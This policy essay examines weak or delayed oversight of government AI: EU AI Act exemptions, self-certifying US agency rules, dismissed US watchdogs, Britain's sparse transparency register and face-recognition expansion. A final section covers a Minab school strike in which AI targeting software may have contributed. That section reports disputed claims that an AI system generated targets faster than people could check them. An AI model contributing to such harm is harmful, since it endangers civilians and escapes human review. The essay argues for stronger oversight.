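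The original Act already contained the 2030 date. The amendment postponed the start of the duties, which gave agencies another 16 months to deploy systems that qualify for the exemption. An agency that launches a benefits agent in November 2027 can wait until August 2030 to comply, while one that launches an identical new product in January 2028 must comply immediately. An agency in a hurry therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027, when its national supervisor may still be hiring.

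The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model if the design is unchanged. If one city lawfully starts using a fraud-scoring system before the deadline, another could install the same system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. The second city would be adopting a system that had already been exempt from the requirements for over a year, even if the country had an excellent regulator by then.

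How long an advanced system keeps the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. If a new underlying model counts, most AI agents will lose the exemption at their first upgrade. A fraud-scoring system may run unchanged for years, so it could stay exempt until 2030. The exemption would then be most useful for systems like those in the Dutch and Australian scandals.

### US agencies that check themselves

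The US has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main AI rules for federal agencies come from the White House budget office, which issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. The memorandum required agencies, by that December, to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless they followed minimum practices or obtained an extension or waiver. At the end of the year, agencies disclosed more than 1,700 uses of AI and classified 227 of them as affecting rights or safety.

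The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept the central idea. The new memorandum gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, including systems that are the main basis for decisions on government benefits. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained human overseers and a way for people to appeal. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must stop it.

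The American rule is stricter than the European postponement in that an agency must stop using a system if the safeguards are missing. But the agency itself decides which uses are high-impact and whether it has met the requirements. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use with a written justification, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. No independent regulator had to approve any system at the April 2026 deadline. An agency that shut nothing down may have met every requirement, or its tests may have been too weak to find a problem.

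Agencies' compliance with AI requirements was in doubt before either memorandum. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements from two executive orders and one statute on AI. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published the required list of AI uses, including some that clearly used machine learning. Agencies may have done some of the required work without publishing evidence of it.

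In the month of the deadline, the lawyer Arthur Sidney argued in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that agencies were neglecting a more basic question. He wanted each agency to decide, before deploying a system, who can halt it. He also wanted records of who approved the system and any limits on its use, and contracts that guarantee notice of changes and access to logs and test results. The article is an opinion piece and gives no examples of agencies that lacked these things. Its proposals would still cost agencies little, and a future regulator would need the same records and contract terms.

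### Overseers removed in Washington

Inspectors general work inside US federal agencies, where they can investigate waste, fraud and abuse and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They are well placed to examine an AI benefits agent because they already have access to agency records. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires.

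Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge found that their dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, reasoning that the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again. The notice rule made it easy to prove that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't prevent them.

The president also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. That left the board with one member and no quorum, so it could not open new investigations or issue reports as a board. Two of the three sued, and a district court ruled in May that their removal was unlawful. An appeals court suspended that ruling in July, which put them out of office again while the case continued.

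Neither institution regulated government AI, and the board dealt only with counterterrorism. But a precondition would not protect claimants for long if a president could satisfy it with a working regulator and then dismiss the regulator's leaders. A rule could suspend new deployments whenever the regulator lost its quorum, as some of the aviation restrictions do when a country's oversight falls below standard. A president who left too many seats empty would then be unable to start new deployments. Congress would have to put the rule in a statute, since a president can withdraw a budget-office memorandum at any time.

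### Transparency records and face recognition in Britain

Britain has tried to make its government's use of algorithms public before giving anyone a general power to regulate it. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies should publish what a tool does, what data it uses and how people review its results. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, with exemptions for matters such as national security. By January 2025, only 33 records had been published, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

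Nobody could tell how many tools were missing from the register, because there was no complete list to compare it with. In an autumn 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, 37 per cent of 87 government bodies had already deployed AI. The standard has no regulator of its own to inspect departments or penalise them for leaving a tool out. The Information Commission could investigate misuse of personal data, but its predecessor had chosen to fine public bodies less often. An inspector who used the register to choose targets would first need to look for tools missing from it.

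Police face recognition is closer to a case of building oversight alongside deployment. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police continued to use the technology under revised policies, data protection law and official guidance. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework and a new body to oversee the technology. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of vans with live face recognition from 10 to 50.

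Courts and other watchdogs already provide some oversight of how the police use the cameras. But the government planned a fivefold increase in camera vans while it was still asking the public what the new overseer should do. It could have kept the number at 10 until that body could inspect the watchlists and wrongful stops. The police would have lost some chances to find wanted people, but they would have kept the vans they already had.

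### Military AI and the strike on Minab

Most of these rules don't cover the armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US budget office's memorandum excludes national security systems. Defence departments have their own rules. The Pentagon, for example, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But the people who check compliance are usually in the same chain of command as those they check, and much of the evidence is secret.

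The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how quickly such systems can operate. Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one every 86 seconds, though many people may have worked on different targets at once. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

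The software's role in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

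If the intelligence was out of date, a person working without AI could have chosen the same target. The software might still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need logs showing the date of the latest image of the school, any warnings, and how long the reviewer spent on the file. If no one outside the chain of command can see those records, the public has to choose between the accounts of anonymous officials and those of a company with a reputation to protect.

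The harm from a wrong strike is irreversible, so the case for having oversight first is stronger for targeting than for benefits, but such oversight is also much harder to arrange. An outside regulator can't approve each target during a war, and a government that believes it is under threat won't switch off a useful system because an inspector has resigned. Inspectors with security clearance could do more in peacetime. They could test the system on old target files that contain deliberate errors and measure how many the operators catch at wartime speed. They could also require the system to flag any target whose latest image is more than a few weeks old. Neither step would reveal the system's methods to an enemy, but the armed forces would have to let people outside the chain of command see how often it fails.
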